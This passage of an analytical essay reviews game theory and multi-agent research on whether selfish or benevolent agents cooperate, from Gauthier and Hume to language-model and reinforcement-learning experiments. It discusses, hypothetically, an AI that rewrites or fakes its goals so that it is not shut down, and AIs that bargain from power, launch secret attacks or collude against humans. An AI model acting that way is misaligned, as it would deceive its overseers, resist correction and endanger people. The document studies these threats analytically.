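Tit for tat did this without any concern for its opponents, but its success depended on which other programs entered. Against programs that always defect, it loses the first round of every match and gains nothing afterwards.

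### Gauthier's constrained maximizers

Repetition can't encourage cooperation between two agents who will never meet again. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that a selfish agent could still have a reason to become cooperative, because other agents judge what kind of agent it is and treat it accordingly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* credits Richard Braithwaite with the first formal attempt to use game theory in ethics, in a 1954 lecture. Gauthier applied game theory to a much older problem, posed by the "Foole" in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever doing so benefits him.

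The Foole is what Gauthier calls a straightforward maximizer, an agent that always takes the action that is best for itself. A constrained maximizer keeps to a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement as long as it expects its partners to do the same, and otherwise behaves like the Foole. Neither needs to care about anyone else, so a constrained maximizer can have a cooperative disposition without social motivation.

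If everyone could read everyone else's disposition, constrained maximizers would cooperate with each other and defect against the rest. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, they would get 2 from each other, and a straightforward maximizer would never get more than 1. If nobody could read anyone else's disposition, straightforward maximizers would do better. Gauthier thought people are somewhere in between, which he called "translucent".

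Let p be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let q be the chance that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and cooperates with it, and let r be the constrained maximizers' share of the population. In all other cases both players defect and get 1. Compared with that 1, a constrained maximizer gains 1 when it cooperates with its own kind and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. It therefore expects

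1 + rp − (1 − r)q

A straightforward maximizer gains 2 whenever it exploits somebody, so it expects

1 + 2rq

The constrained disposition pays if the first expression is larger. Subtracting 1 from both and dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r

When half the population is constrained (r = 1/2), constrained maximizers do better than the others only if p/q is above 3. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and constrained maximizers expect 1.3 while the others expect 1.2. If only a quarter of the population is constrained, the ratio must be above 5, and with the same p and q they expect 1.05 while the others expect 1.1. At these values of p and q, constrained maximizers do better only if they make up more than a third of the population. The first constrained maximizer in a population of Fooles has nobody to cooperate with and can only lose by its mistakes. Even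 if nearly everyone is constrained, p must be more than twice q, because exploiting a partner gains 2 and cooperating with one gains only 1.

The model leaves out the case where one constrained maximizer recognises another but is not recognised in return, so that the first cooperates and the second defects. Franssen added this possibility to Gauthier's argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the payoffs used here, and if each agent judges the other independently, the condition keeps the same form, but p now means one agent's chance of recognising another. The form is unchanged because such a pair gets 0 and 3, and the average of 1.5 is halfway between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation.

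Franssen made a more serious criticism, arguing that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single agent that enters a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents meet, each chooses a disposition while the other is choosing too. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, a constrained maximizer gets 1.8 if its partner is constrained and 0.8 if it isn't, while a straightforward maximizer gets 1.4 and 1 in the same cases. Each should therefore become constrained if it expects the other to, and not otherwise. Gauthier's argument shows that a cooperative disposition can be worth having, but selfish agents could still fail to adopt it because neither expects the other to.

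### Does a good disposition make each act rational?

Suppose a cooperative disposition benefits an agent, and the agent acquires it. The agent then meets a partner who is about to cooperate, and can get a payoff of 3 by defecting or 2 by cooperating. Many critics say defecting is still the rational choice, even if the agent was wise to become cooperative.

An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports them. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, even though his actions under its influence are not.

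Gauthier replied by revising the theory of rational choice. *Preference's Progress* (1991) explains that on the standard theory, a choice is rational if it maximises the agent's own expected utility, which is why both players defect. On Gauthier's theory, a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. Awkwardly, this meant that if a disposition to retaliate was the best way to deter an attack, it would be rational to retaliate after deterrence had failed, even if doing so was ruinous.

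In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier narrowed the principle, arguing that it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves the agent better off than if she had never made it. Someone who keeps an agreement in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 2, which beats the 1 she would have had without any agreement. Someone who carries out a failed threat usually ends up worse off than if she had never threatened. The new principle handles threats better, but the Foole can still ask why he should compare 2 with 1 when he could get 3 by breaking the agreement. Looking back on *Morals by Agreement* 25 years after it was published, Gauthier still held that rational agents would sometimes take less than they could get, but he no longer relied on constrained maximization, the idea that a maximizer puts this constraint on itself, to explain why.

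An agent could also avoid the problem by changing what it wants, which is the "rational self-alteration" in the subtitle of *Preference's Progress*. If it came to prefer cooperating with cooperators, it would no longer be tempted to defect, and its every cooperative act would be rational under the received theory. People can't usually change their preferences at will, but a computer program might be able to.

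### An AI that rewrites its goals to gain trust

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine an AI that wants only paperclips. When it reaches human-level intelligence, it realises that its programmers will probably turn it off, because its interests clash with theirs. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know it had no reason to keep the promise once it stopped fearing them. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what its programmers want. It expects to make more paperclips this way because it expects to stay switched on.

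The AI then notices that people outside its circle of concern have good reason to fear it, so it gives a third of the weight to human flourishing. It rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read, in case people think it is pretending. It no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

The change could be rational by the AI's original standard. Suppose the AI would make 100 tonnes of paperclips if left running with its old goals, but there is only a 20% chance that its programmers would leave it running. With the new goals, it would make 60 tonnes if left running, and the chance would be 90%. It therefore expects to make 20 tonnes if it keeps its goals and 54 if it changes them. Its concern for its programmers begins as a means to making paperclips but becomes a final goal after the change.

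Miller and colleagues give three conditions for an AI to change its goals in this way. The AI must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals at least partly. The second condition fails for an AI that is by far the most powerful agent in its environment. In the example, the AI keeps its old goals if its chance of surviving with them is above 0.54, and a more powerful AI has a better chance. Miller and colleagues accept that an AI which quickly became the most powerful agent would probably never change its goals. They therefore dispute only a strong version of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which claims that the thesis holds in every environment.

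The third condition is hard to meet without a reliable way to tell what an AI's goals are and whether it has faked a change in them. An AI would serve its old goals best by only pretending to change them, so other agents would look for evidence that is hard to counterfeit. More subtly, an AI could sincerely change its goals but hide a virus in itself that later restores the old ones. In the story, the reformed AI searches itself for such a virus because it now dreads becoming what it was.

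If the conditions hold, an AI may be unable to avoid the question of its honesty. Miller and colleagues compare it to a business negotiator who could cast a spell on themselves before the negotiation that visibly forces them to tell the truth. Once everyone knows the spell exists, a negotiator who doesn't use it looks dishonest.

Visible goals have uses besides gaining trust. An AI could give itself a hatred of yielding to blackmail, or make its threats believable by giving itself a desire for revenge even when revenge would harm it. Suppose two agents must split $100 and get nothing if they disagree. An agent that would suffer enormously from receiving less than $80 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will get nothing. Self-modification therefore favours whatever goals bring better treatment, which only sometimes include concern for others. Miller and colleagues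 expect that in fierce competition between many equally advanced AIs, each would give up nearly all its original goals for ones that influence its rivals. If people have nothing the AIs need, those goals need not include any concern for people.

### Language models under four mechanisms

Contracts and similar institutions can work even when nobody can see anyone's goals. Tewolde and colleagues tested several of them on six language models from 2024 and 2025, each told to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash, which counted as two because it was tested both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

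The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the Public Goods game, each of three players decides whether to put 1 into a pool. The pool grows by half and is split equally, so a player gets back only half of its own contribution. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices are equal, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. If both choose 5, each earns 5, but a seller who drops to 4 earns 6, and the same incentive to undercut leads them step by step to 2. In the Trust game, one player decides whether to invest, and the other, without seeing that choice, decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does, but the second player always does better by keeping the returns.

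Without any further arrangement, the newer models defected as described earlier, whether or not they reasoned step by step. Tewolde and colleagues then added four mechanisms:

- **Repetition.** A model plays the same partner again and again and sees what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation.** A model gets a new partner each round and sees the partner's recent record. In a second version, it also sees the records of the partner's earlier partners.
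- **Mediation.** A model may hand its decision to a mediator, whose rule all the players know in advance.
- **Contracts.** The players may agree on payments to each other that depend on what each of them does.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than deciding for oneself, and it is better if the other player also delegates. A good contract might require a defector to pay 2 to a partner who cooperated. A lone cooperator then gets 0 + 2 = 2 and a lone defector gets 3 − 2 = 1, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves, vote on the proposals, and then decide whether to use the winning one.

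Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish rational players, though repetition and reputation do so only if further rounds are likely enough. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory doesn't predict which outcome the models would reach. Over more than 50,000 decisions, the four mechanisms produced very different results. In the table, 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates.

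| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After simulated selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation (partner's record) | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation (earlier partners' records too) | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a society in which users gradually move to whichever models earn more. The effect on cooperation depended on the rules of the game. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, the shift drove out the more cooperative GPT-4o and made everyone poorer. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the shift raised cooperation to between 90 and 100 per cent.

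Contracts did well because one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In the Public Goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate to a mediator even when that was their best choice, but they did better once a contract had changed the payoffs. Contracts also carried a risk for generous players. Claude averaged 0.85 in the Public Goods game under contracts, less than the 1 that everybody gets when nobody contributes, although this varied widely between runs.

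Repetition increased cooperation much more with a fixed partner than with changing ones. In the reputation games, all the models except the two Gemini models defected at least half the time in the first round of the Public Goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma, before anyone had a record. When a partner had defected in its previous round, models defected against it 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

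The models cooperated less when they had information about a partner's earlier partners, even though in theory a player needs this information to tell a free rider from someone who was punishing a free rider. In additional Prisoner's Dilemma tests, they also cooperated more in the reputation games when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter future should make a good reputation less valuable. Changing the chance of another round made little difference to play with a fixed partner, which fits the theory because all the chances tested (0.7 to 0.9) were above the threshold of 1/2.

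Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to search the models' written reasoning for 15 kinds of justification, excluding the Gemini model that wrote no reasoning. The most common reasons for cooperating under the mechanisms were the model's own payoff and the best response to what other rational players would do. Trust and influencing the partner's later behaviour appeared mostly in the repetition and reputation games. In the reputation games, uncertainty about the other players appeared in the reasoning for 58 per cent of decisions. Reasons such as conforming to a norm or avoiding unequal outcomes almost never appeared.

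The models' stated reasons are what we would expect from asocial agents that have learned that cooperation pays. But these reasons are poor evidence of motives, given the models' instructions and the fact that written reasoning may not reveal what caused a choice. The experiment is better evidence about institutions, since it shows that contracts and mediators can get a mixed group of selfish players to cooperate.

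### Trade between unequal powers

In these experiments, a computer carried out every contract exactly as written, whereas the effectiveness of a real-world contract depends on the power of whoever enforces it.

Some people expect the law to give AI systems a reason to cooperate, as it does for companies and citizens. They imagine an unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those people wanted it to have, that is about as capable as a person and wants to maximise paperclips. If it steals or commits fraud, people may shut it down, which would end its paperclip production. If the law lets it own property and trade, it can make or buy paperclips openly. On this view, nearly all unaligned AIs would then prefer trade to crime, except for the few that wanted to steal or hurt people for its own sake.

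People who hold this view also think that humans behave well largely because societies have made cheating unprofitable. When a new form of cheating works, such as having chatbots write student essays, it spreads until somebody changes the rules. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that a conflict of interests is not enough to explain war between rational states. Because war destroys lives and resources, there is usually some way to divide the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting.

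But the terms of that division depend on each side's chance of winning a fight and what it would lose by fighting. Suppose an AI and humanity both want resources worth 100. The AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. The AI expects 30 − 10 = 20 from a fight and people expect 70 − 10 = 60, so both prefer any settlement that gives the AI between 20 and 40. Now suppose the AI has a 99 per cent chance of winning and would lose only 1 by fighting, so it expects 98 from a fight. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but it would leave people with at most 2, and they would probably call it extortion.

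Fearon also explained why bargaining can fail. Each side may bluff about its strength, and a side whose power is growing can't credibly promise not to demand more later. Both problems could arise with an AI that is rapidly becoming more capable. Some attacks also benefit the attacker only if they stay secret. An AI that could profit from a pandemic might start one if it thought it would escape detection, and it could not openly bargain over the threat without alerting everyone.

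Legal punishment can make an attack less attractive. In the earlier example, an agent with no concern for people got 10 by working with them and 100 by seizing their resources, so it attacked once its chance of success passed 0.1. If it loses 90 when an attack fails, it waits until the chance passes about 0.53, and if it loses 900, it waits until 0.91. No finite penalty stops an agent that is certain to succeed. Punishment therefore protects people for as long as they, or other AIs willing to act for them, can defeat an attack reasonably often.

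Defenders of trade reply that people would also become less of an obstacle as they lost power. Modern states seldom have a reason to fight hunter-gatherers, who no longer stand in their way. This is not very reassuring, since hunter-gatherers have lost most of their land to people who had no quarrel with them and simply wanted it. Defenders add that AIs might adopt a norm of sparing weaker agents, because each AI could one day be weak compared with its successors. This argument is stronger, but the norm could protect outdated AIs and leave people out. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents can cooperate by colluding at others' expense. Purely selfish AIs that were good at making agreements with each other might agree to divide up what people own.

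Philosophers who base justice on mutual advantage have long recognised this limit. In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak to resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought that humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but that justice would not restrain us. Gauthier accepted that people and animals with nothing to offer fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Their treatment then depends on kindness, which an asocial agent lacks.

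### Designing for knaves

Assuming that agents are asocial may still be useful for someone designing safeguards, even if the assumption is false of most AI systems. Hume discussed a similar assumption about politicians in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741). Political writers held as a maxim that in designing a constitution "every man ought to be supposed a knave". Hume found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics and false in fact. He explained that honour restrains people in private life but restrains them much less when they act in a party, because they can count on their own side's approval.

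The maxim is attractive because it seems cautious. Safeguards that hold against a knave should also hold against somebody better, if we assume that the safeguards don't change that person's motives.

Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested a small safeguard of this kind in ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel (*A Fine Is a Price*, 2000). Parents had to collect their children by four o'clock, and when some came late, a teacher had to stay behind. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. The other four served as a comparison. If parents were ordinary selfish agents who already came late whenever it suited them, the fine should have made them late less often.

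Instead, the number of parents who came late to the six centres almost doubled over the following weeks, while the comparison centres showed no such increase. The six centres dropped the fine at the start of the seventeenth week, but late arrivals stayed at the higher level until the study ended in the twentieth.

One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on a teacher until the fine turned her time into something they could buy, and that removing the fine didn't bring the guilt back. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered an explanation that doesn't involve guilt. Parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. The small fine suggested that nothing worse was coming, a conclusion that even an asocial parent could have drawn. The experiment therefore shows that a weak penalty can backfire,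 but is less conclusive about why. A large enough fine would presumably have worked under either explanation.

The economist Samuel Bowles collected many other cases in *The Moral Economy* (2016) and argued that incentives can displace the motives that already led people to behave well. In late 2001, the Boston fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as the year before. Bowles argues that people also infer from an incentive what their employer thinks of them and what kind of behaviour the situation calls for, so a policy designed for self-interested people may make people more self-interested.

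Incentives don't always have this effect. When Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, bag use fell by 94 per cent within weeks. The government had explained the tax in a public campaign, and Bowles thinks shoppers took it as a reminder of a duty to the environment, whereas the parents in Haifa had taken the fine as the price of a service.

If an AI is asocial anyway, the only drawback of following Hume's maxim is the expense of the safeguards, because the AI has no better motives to displace. If an AI does have some concern for people, rewards and penalties might weaken it, especially if developers also use them in training, which changes the system itself. Experiments on parents and firefighters can't tell us whether this would happen. A designer who is unsure can favour safeguards that don't attach a penalty to bad behaviour, such as limits on what a system can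 access. These limits work on a self-interested agent, and they don't give a better one reason to think that harm is acceptable as long as it accepts the penalty.

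## The case for agents that adopt others' goals

Contracts and penalties restrain an asocial agent only while somebody can enforce them. An agent that adopts other people's goals has a reason to help them even when nobody can reward or punish it. Nearly everyone in the early years of multi-agent research, the study of systems of interacting programs, assumed that the programs would be helpful in this way. Critics soon attacked the assumption, and the two sides argued about whether an independent agent would ever adopt another's goal.

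### The benevolent agent assumption

Early researchers divided a task among several programs in the hope of finishing it faster. In *Deals Among Rational Agents*, Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) pointed out that the programs in virtually all of this work had identical or non-conflicting goals. They shared their data and carried out whatever tasks the others requested. Rosenschein and Genesereth called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and thought it severely limited where the results could apply.

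One of their examples was an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another secretary. It has to compromise while still representing its owner's wishes. Another was a self-driving military vehicle that meets a vehicle from an allied army with different goals, or an enemy vehicle when both would gain by avoiding a fight for now. Agents that share a goal can still have conflicts. Robots building a space station all want it finished, but one may run low on fuel just when another needs its help.

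They proposed replacing the assumption with a procedure for making deals. Each agent lists the joint outcomes it would accept, an arbiter picks one that appears on every list, and the agents must then carry it out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, each agent can expect 1 without a deal, so it only needs to list the outcomes that give it 2 or 3. Mutual cooperation is the only outcome on both lists. The procedure works without goodwill between the agents, provided the arbiter's decisions bind them.

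The word "benevolent" caused some confusion. Mohamed and Huhns, in *Multiagent Benevolence as a Societal Norm*, report that some researchers used it for agents with common goals and others for agents that accept every request. They also report a 1987 objection that agents with a common goal may be selfish, since each acts only on its own interpretation of the goal. Two agents can have the same goal without either adopting the other's, as in the example of the two strangers running for the same train.

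### Why take on someone else's goal?

Cristiano Castelfranchi, an Italian cognitive scientist, and his colleagues Rosaria Conte and Maria Miceli asked why an agent with its own goals would adopt another's. In *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society*, Castelfranchi (2011) points out that adopting a goal requires a belief about what the other agent wants but no particular motive. He classifies adoption as terminal, instrumental or cooperative according to the agent's reason for it.

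Someone who anonymously pays off a stranger's debt, expecting nothing in return, has adopted the stranger's goal terminally. Castelfranchi thinks this is rare.

His example of instrumental adoption is Adam Smith's butcher, who provides our dinner out of regard for his own interest. The butcher has to understand what his customers want and work to provide it, but he does not care about their dinner for its own sake. Mohamed and Huhns give the harsher example of people who feed chickens, which serves both the chickens' goal of growing and the people's goal of eating them.

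In cooperative adoption, two agents depend on each other for the same goal. Two people may both want to move a table that neither can lift alone, so each helps the other to lift it. Castelfranchi says that one might count this as instrumental adoption, but he thinks the situation is significantly different. A butcher can gain by taking the money and keeping the meat, while someone who lets go of the table defeats their own goal. (Goals that a group holds jointly may be different again.)

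An agent's motive for adopting a goal matters when circumstances change. The butcher stops serving customers who can't pay, and someone who becomes strong enough to lift the table alone no longer needs a partner. A terminal adopter has no such reason to stop helping. People who worry about AI systems that outgrow their need for human partners would therefore want terminal adoption.

### Can a benevolent agent be autonomous?

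Some researchers thought that truly independent agents would not adopt others' goals as ends in themselves. Luck and d'Inverno (1998), in *Motivated Behaviour for Goal Adoption*, call an agent autonomous if it generates its own goals from motivations such as hunger or greed. Greed is not itself a goal, but it can give rise to the goal of robbing a bank. Anne doesn't need to persuade a cup to hold her tea, because it has no motivations, but if she asks Bill to help her move a table, he may refuse. On their account, he will agree only if it is to his "motivational advantage", meaning that no other set of goals he knows of would serve his motivations better. He may also drop the goal later if Anne upsets some other arrangement that matters to him.

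Mohamed and Huhns quote stronger statements from the same period. Luck and d'Inverno wrote in 1996 that an autonomous agent would behave in a strictly selfish manner, and Castelfranchi wrote in 1995 that universally benevolent agents are "neither autonomous nor rational".

Mohamed and Huhns reply that these critics were thinking of agents that do whatever others ask. They imagine a driver who stops to move a mattress off the road so that other cars can pass. Nobody asked the driver to stop, and nobody will punish a driver who goes around the mattress. By their definition, a benevolent agent helps voluntarily, means to benefit its society and expects no immediate reward. It helps while pursuing its own goal, and the help neither advances nor prevents that goal.

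The reply answers the charge that benevolence is mere obedience, but it doesn't settle whether an autonomous agent could help for another's sake. That depends on what counts as a motivational advantage. *Goal Generation and Adoption in Hierarchical Agent Models* (Luck and d'Inverno, 1995) defines a motivation as any desire or preference that can lead an agent to generate or adopt goals. A wish for Anne to get her table moved fits this definition, so if Bill has that wish, he can help her for her own sake and still act to his motivational advantage. The conclusion that autonomous agents are selfish follows only if all their motivations are selfish, which the definition doesn't require. Castelfranchi (2011) also states that "self-motivated" does not mean "selfish".

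A machine can be autonomous even if its designers gave it the wish to help. Castelfranchi lists both evolution and design as origins of goals, and people didn't choose the motives they were born with. If having a motive from outside ruled out autonomy, selfish agents wouldn't be autonomous either.

### A mattress in the road

Castelfranchi and his colleagues had also called benevolence irrational, because a benevolent agent uses its resources to help others and gets nothing in return. Mohamed and Huhns answered that members of a society benefit when the society does well, and wrote a simulation to find out when helping benefits everyone.

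In the simulation, cars travel along a road 32 units long, and a new car enters about every four clock cycles. A mattress may fall behind a car roughly once every ten cycles. A helpful driver takes 10 cycles to remove it, while an unhelpful driver takes 5 cycles to go around it. Each driver has a random time limit of 32 to 96 cycles, and helpful drivers stop removing mattresses when they have no time to spare. Mohamed and Huhns varied one setting at a time, ran each simulation for 2,000 cycles, and measured how long cars took on average to travel the road.

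- **Traffic.** Helpful drivers finished faster on average at every level of traffic, though the difference was small once the chance of a new car exceeded 80 per cent.
- **Mattresses.** Helpful drivers did better up to a mattress probability of about 40 per cent. Above that, there was no significant difference.
- **Mixed populations.** Travel times improved dramatically once more than 20 per cent of drivers were helpful, but changed little beyond 50 per cent.

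These figures compare whole roads, not helpful and unhelpful drivers on the same road. Removing a mattress takes a driver 5 cycles longer than going around it, but if n cars behind would otherwise have gone around it, they save 5n cycles in total. A driver who weights other drivers' time by λ will therefore stop to remove it if 5nλ > 5, or λ > 1/n. With ten cars behind, any λ above 0.1 is enough. If a new mattress falls after only one car has passed, even a driver with λ = 1 gains nothing by stopping, which fits the result for roads covered in mattresses.

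A driver with λ = 0 never stops, but still benefits when others do. The simulation shows that benevolence can be good for a group, but not that helping is in the helper's own interest. Mohamed and Huhns suggest that helpers may inspire others to help, but their simulation can't test this because the drivers don't learn from each other.

In *Effects of different interaction attitudes on a multi-agent system performance*, Cesta, Miceli and Rizzo (1996) studied helpers alongside agents that exploit them. They defined four types of simple agent (solitary, parasite, selfish and social) by how self-sufficient the agents were and whether they gave help. The social agents gave and sought help, and they tolerated exploiters without endangering the whole system. Self-sufficiency was also important, compared with depending entirely on others or exploiting them.

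*Coexisting agents* (Cesta and Miceli, 2001) brings together three sets of experiments. Social agents had an advantage over self-sufficient ones, withstood exploiters and generally remained robust when giving help was risky. The danger from exploiters depended on their strategy and the environment. The agents' attitudes were fixed, so the experiments don't show whether helpful agents would stay helpful if they could copy more successful exploiters.

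### Edgeworth's coefficient of sympathy

The helpful drivers gave some weight to other people's goals, but their own came first. The Irish economist Francis Edgeworth modelled such partial adoption in *Mathematical Psychics* (1881). He imagined a person who maximises their own utility plus a fraction of another person's, and called the fraction a coefficient of "effective sympathy". If utility here means what each person would enjoy without any sympathy, his formula has the same form as the rule with λ used above.

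Edgeworth was interested in how sympathy affects bargaining. Suppose two people have to divide 100 sacks of grain, and each one's enjoyment is the square root of their share, so that an extra sack matters less to someone who already has many. If both are selfish, they disagree about every possible change, since one person's gain is the other's loss. If each weights the other's enjoyment by λ, a person with s sacks values the division at

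√s + λ√(100 − s)

This is highest when s = 100/(1 + λ²). With λ = 0.5, the best share is 80 sacks, so someone who had 90 would prefer to give 10 away. The two people now disagree only about divisions that leave each with between 20 and 80. With λ = 1, they both want an equal split. Edgeworth concluded that, in general, the range of possible settlements narrows as sympathy grows, until only the one with the greatest total utility remains.

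But the other person may be sympathetic too, and then there are two things to care about. One is the other's payoff, meaning what they receive. The other is their utility, which includes their pleasure or displeasure at what happens to other people. Let two agents receive payoffs x1 and x2, and let each weight the other's utility by λ:

U1 = x1 + λU2

U2 = x2 + λU1

Putting the second equation into the first gives U1 = x1 + λx2 + λ²U1. Collecting the U1 terms and dividing by 1 − λ² gives

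U1 = (x1 + λx2)/(1 − λ²)

For 0 ≤ λ < 1, the denominator is positive and the same for every outcome, so the agent ranks outcomes as it would if it cared only about payoffs, and the threshold for cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma is still 1/2. Only the size of the values changes. At λ = 0.5, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each agent instead of 3, because each also takes pleasure in the other's pleasure. At λ = 1, the equations have no solution unless the payoffs add to zero. With positive payoffs, each agent's pleasure would keep increasing the other's without limit.

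The difference affects behaviour once a third agent is involved. Suppose agent 1 weights agent 2's utility by 0.5, agent 2 weights agent 3's payoff by 0.5, and nobody cares about anyone else. Agent 1 then maximises x1 + 0.5x2 + 0.25x3, so it is kind to agent 3 for agent 2's sake. If agent 2 instead gives agent 3's payoff a weight of −0.5, the last term becomes −0.25x3, and agent 1 will give up some of its own payoff to hurt agent 3 because doing so raises agent 2's utility. Caring about agent 2's utility therefore means partially adopting its goals, including hostile ones. If agent 1 had cared only about agent 2's payoff, it would have been indifferent to agent 3 in both cases.

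### Sympathy and commitment

The economist Amartya Sen doubted that a utility function could capture everything that makes people help each other. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy, in which concern for others affects one's own welfare, from commitment. If you feel ill on hearing that someone is being tortured, you are showing sympathy, whereas if you feel no worse off but think it is wrong and are ready to do something about it, you are showing commitment. Sen considered help given out of sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because the helper also feels better for it. A person acting from commitment may knowingly choose what is worse for their own welfare.

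Sen illustrated this with a story about two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy is angry and says he would have taken the small one. The second replies that the first has no reason to complain, since he got the small apple. Sen points out that the second boy would be right if sympathy had motivated the first, because the first would then have what he wanted. The first boy's anger shows that he would have taken the small apple out of commitment, even though this would have left him worse off.

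Many economists would answer that a utility function can include commitment. If someone's choices are consistent, we can find a function that they maximise and call its value "utility". Sen replied that we then can't infer anything about the person's welfare from their utility, and that this approach makes one ranking represent their interests, welfare and choices. He thought a person with only one such ranking would be something of a fool.

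Committed choices may not be consistent in the required sense. In later work, Sen described a polite guest who won't take the last apple from a basket. She prefers nothing to an apple when there is one apple, but prefers an apple to nothing when there are two, so no fixed ranking of "apple" and "nothing" gives both choices. A utility function can still represent her choices if it treats "the last apple" as a different outcome from "an apple", but it then has to describe her rule of conduct as well as what each person receives, which raising or lowering λ would not do.

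### Agents rewarded for what others get

Before language models became the main subject of such work, researchers tested several social motives in agents trained by reinforcement learning. They made each agent's reward depend partly on other agents' rewards.

Alexander Peysakhovich and Adam Lerer studied learning agents that value a partner's payoff in *Prosocial Learning Agents Solve Generalized Stag Hunts Better than Selfish Ones* (2018). In a Stag Hunt, two hunters do best if both hunt a stag, but a hunter who tries it alone gets nothing, while hunting hares is safe. Suppose a shared stag is worth 4 to each hunter and a hare is worth 3. A selfish hunter goes for the stag only if the chance that the other will too is at least 3/4. For a hunter who weights the other's payoff by λ, the required chance is 3/(4 + 4λ), which is 3/8 when λ = 1. This hunter tries for the stag more readily, which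 gives a selfish partner more opportunity to learn that hunting stag together brings a higher payoff.

Peysakhovich and Lerer found that making one of two agents prosocial could raise the probability that both learned to cooperate, including in more complex games where the agents learned from raw images. The prosocial agent could therefore earn more for itself. This depends on the game. In a Stag Hunt, nobody gains by abandoning a partner who is certain to cooperate, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish partner would learn to defect.

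Edward Hughes and colleagues at DeepMind gave agents a different motive in *Inequity Aversion Improves Cooperation in Intertemporal Social Dilemmas* (2018). The agents lost reward when they fell behind others, which resembles envy, or got ahead of them, which resembles guilt. In one game, apples grew only if some agents left the orchard to clean a river, and guilt helped agents learn to clean it. In another, agents could ruin the orchard by picking too many apples, and envious agents supported cooperation by punishing those who did. Envy does not involve adopting anyone's goal, so cooperation in the second game is not evidence of goal adoption.

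In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Kevin McKee and colleagues used social value orientation, a measure from psychology, which they represented as an angle for an agent's preferred ratio of others' reward to its own. A selfish agent has an angle of 0 degrees, and one that wants equal rewards has an angle of 45 degrees. An agent at 45 degrees prefers 4 for each agent to 0 for itself and 10 for the other, while an agent with λ = 1 prefers the second option because the total is larger. Agents trained in populations with a mixture of orientations performed better, and adapted better to new situations, than agents trained among others with the same orientation.

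Elizaveta Tennant, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi applied the same idea to language models in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2025). They trained a small model on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with two kinds of moral reward. One was the sum of both players' payoffs, which amounts to λ = 1. The other penalised the model for defecting against a partner who had just cooperated, which is closer to Sen's commitment because it concerns the act rather than the payoffs. Moral training could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and some of what it learned carried over to other simple games.

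All these results show that reinforcement learning doesn't have to produce agents that are indifferent to others. They don't yet answer Byrnes's worry about search, because in a game the researchers can add exactly what the other players receive to an agent's reward, and nobody has such a number for how well a person's life is going. (Other researchers have tried to build in empathy instead of adding a reward.)

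### Exploitation and conflicting goals

An agent that accepts every request will work for whoever asks most often. One that weighs its own losses against others' gains is harder to exploit, but it has to rely on its beliefs about what others want. For example, an agent that gives others' gains a weight of λ = 0.4 will give up 1 whenever someone else gains more than 2.5. A person who would gain only 1 can therefore get its help by convincingly claiming a gain of 3. Castelfranchi describes adoption as resting on a belief about another's goal, so anyone who can change that belief can change what the adopter does.

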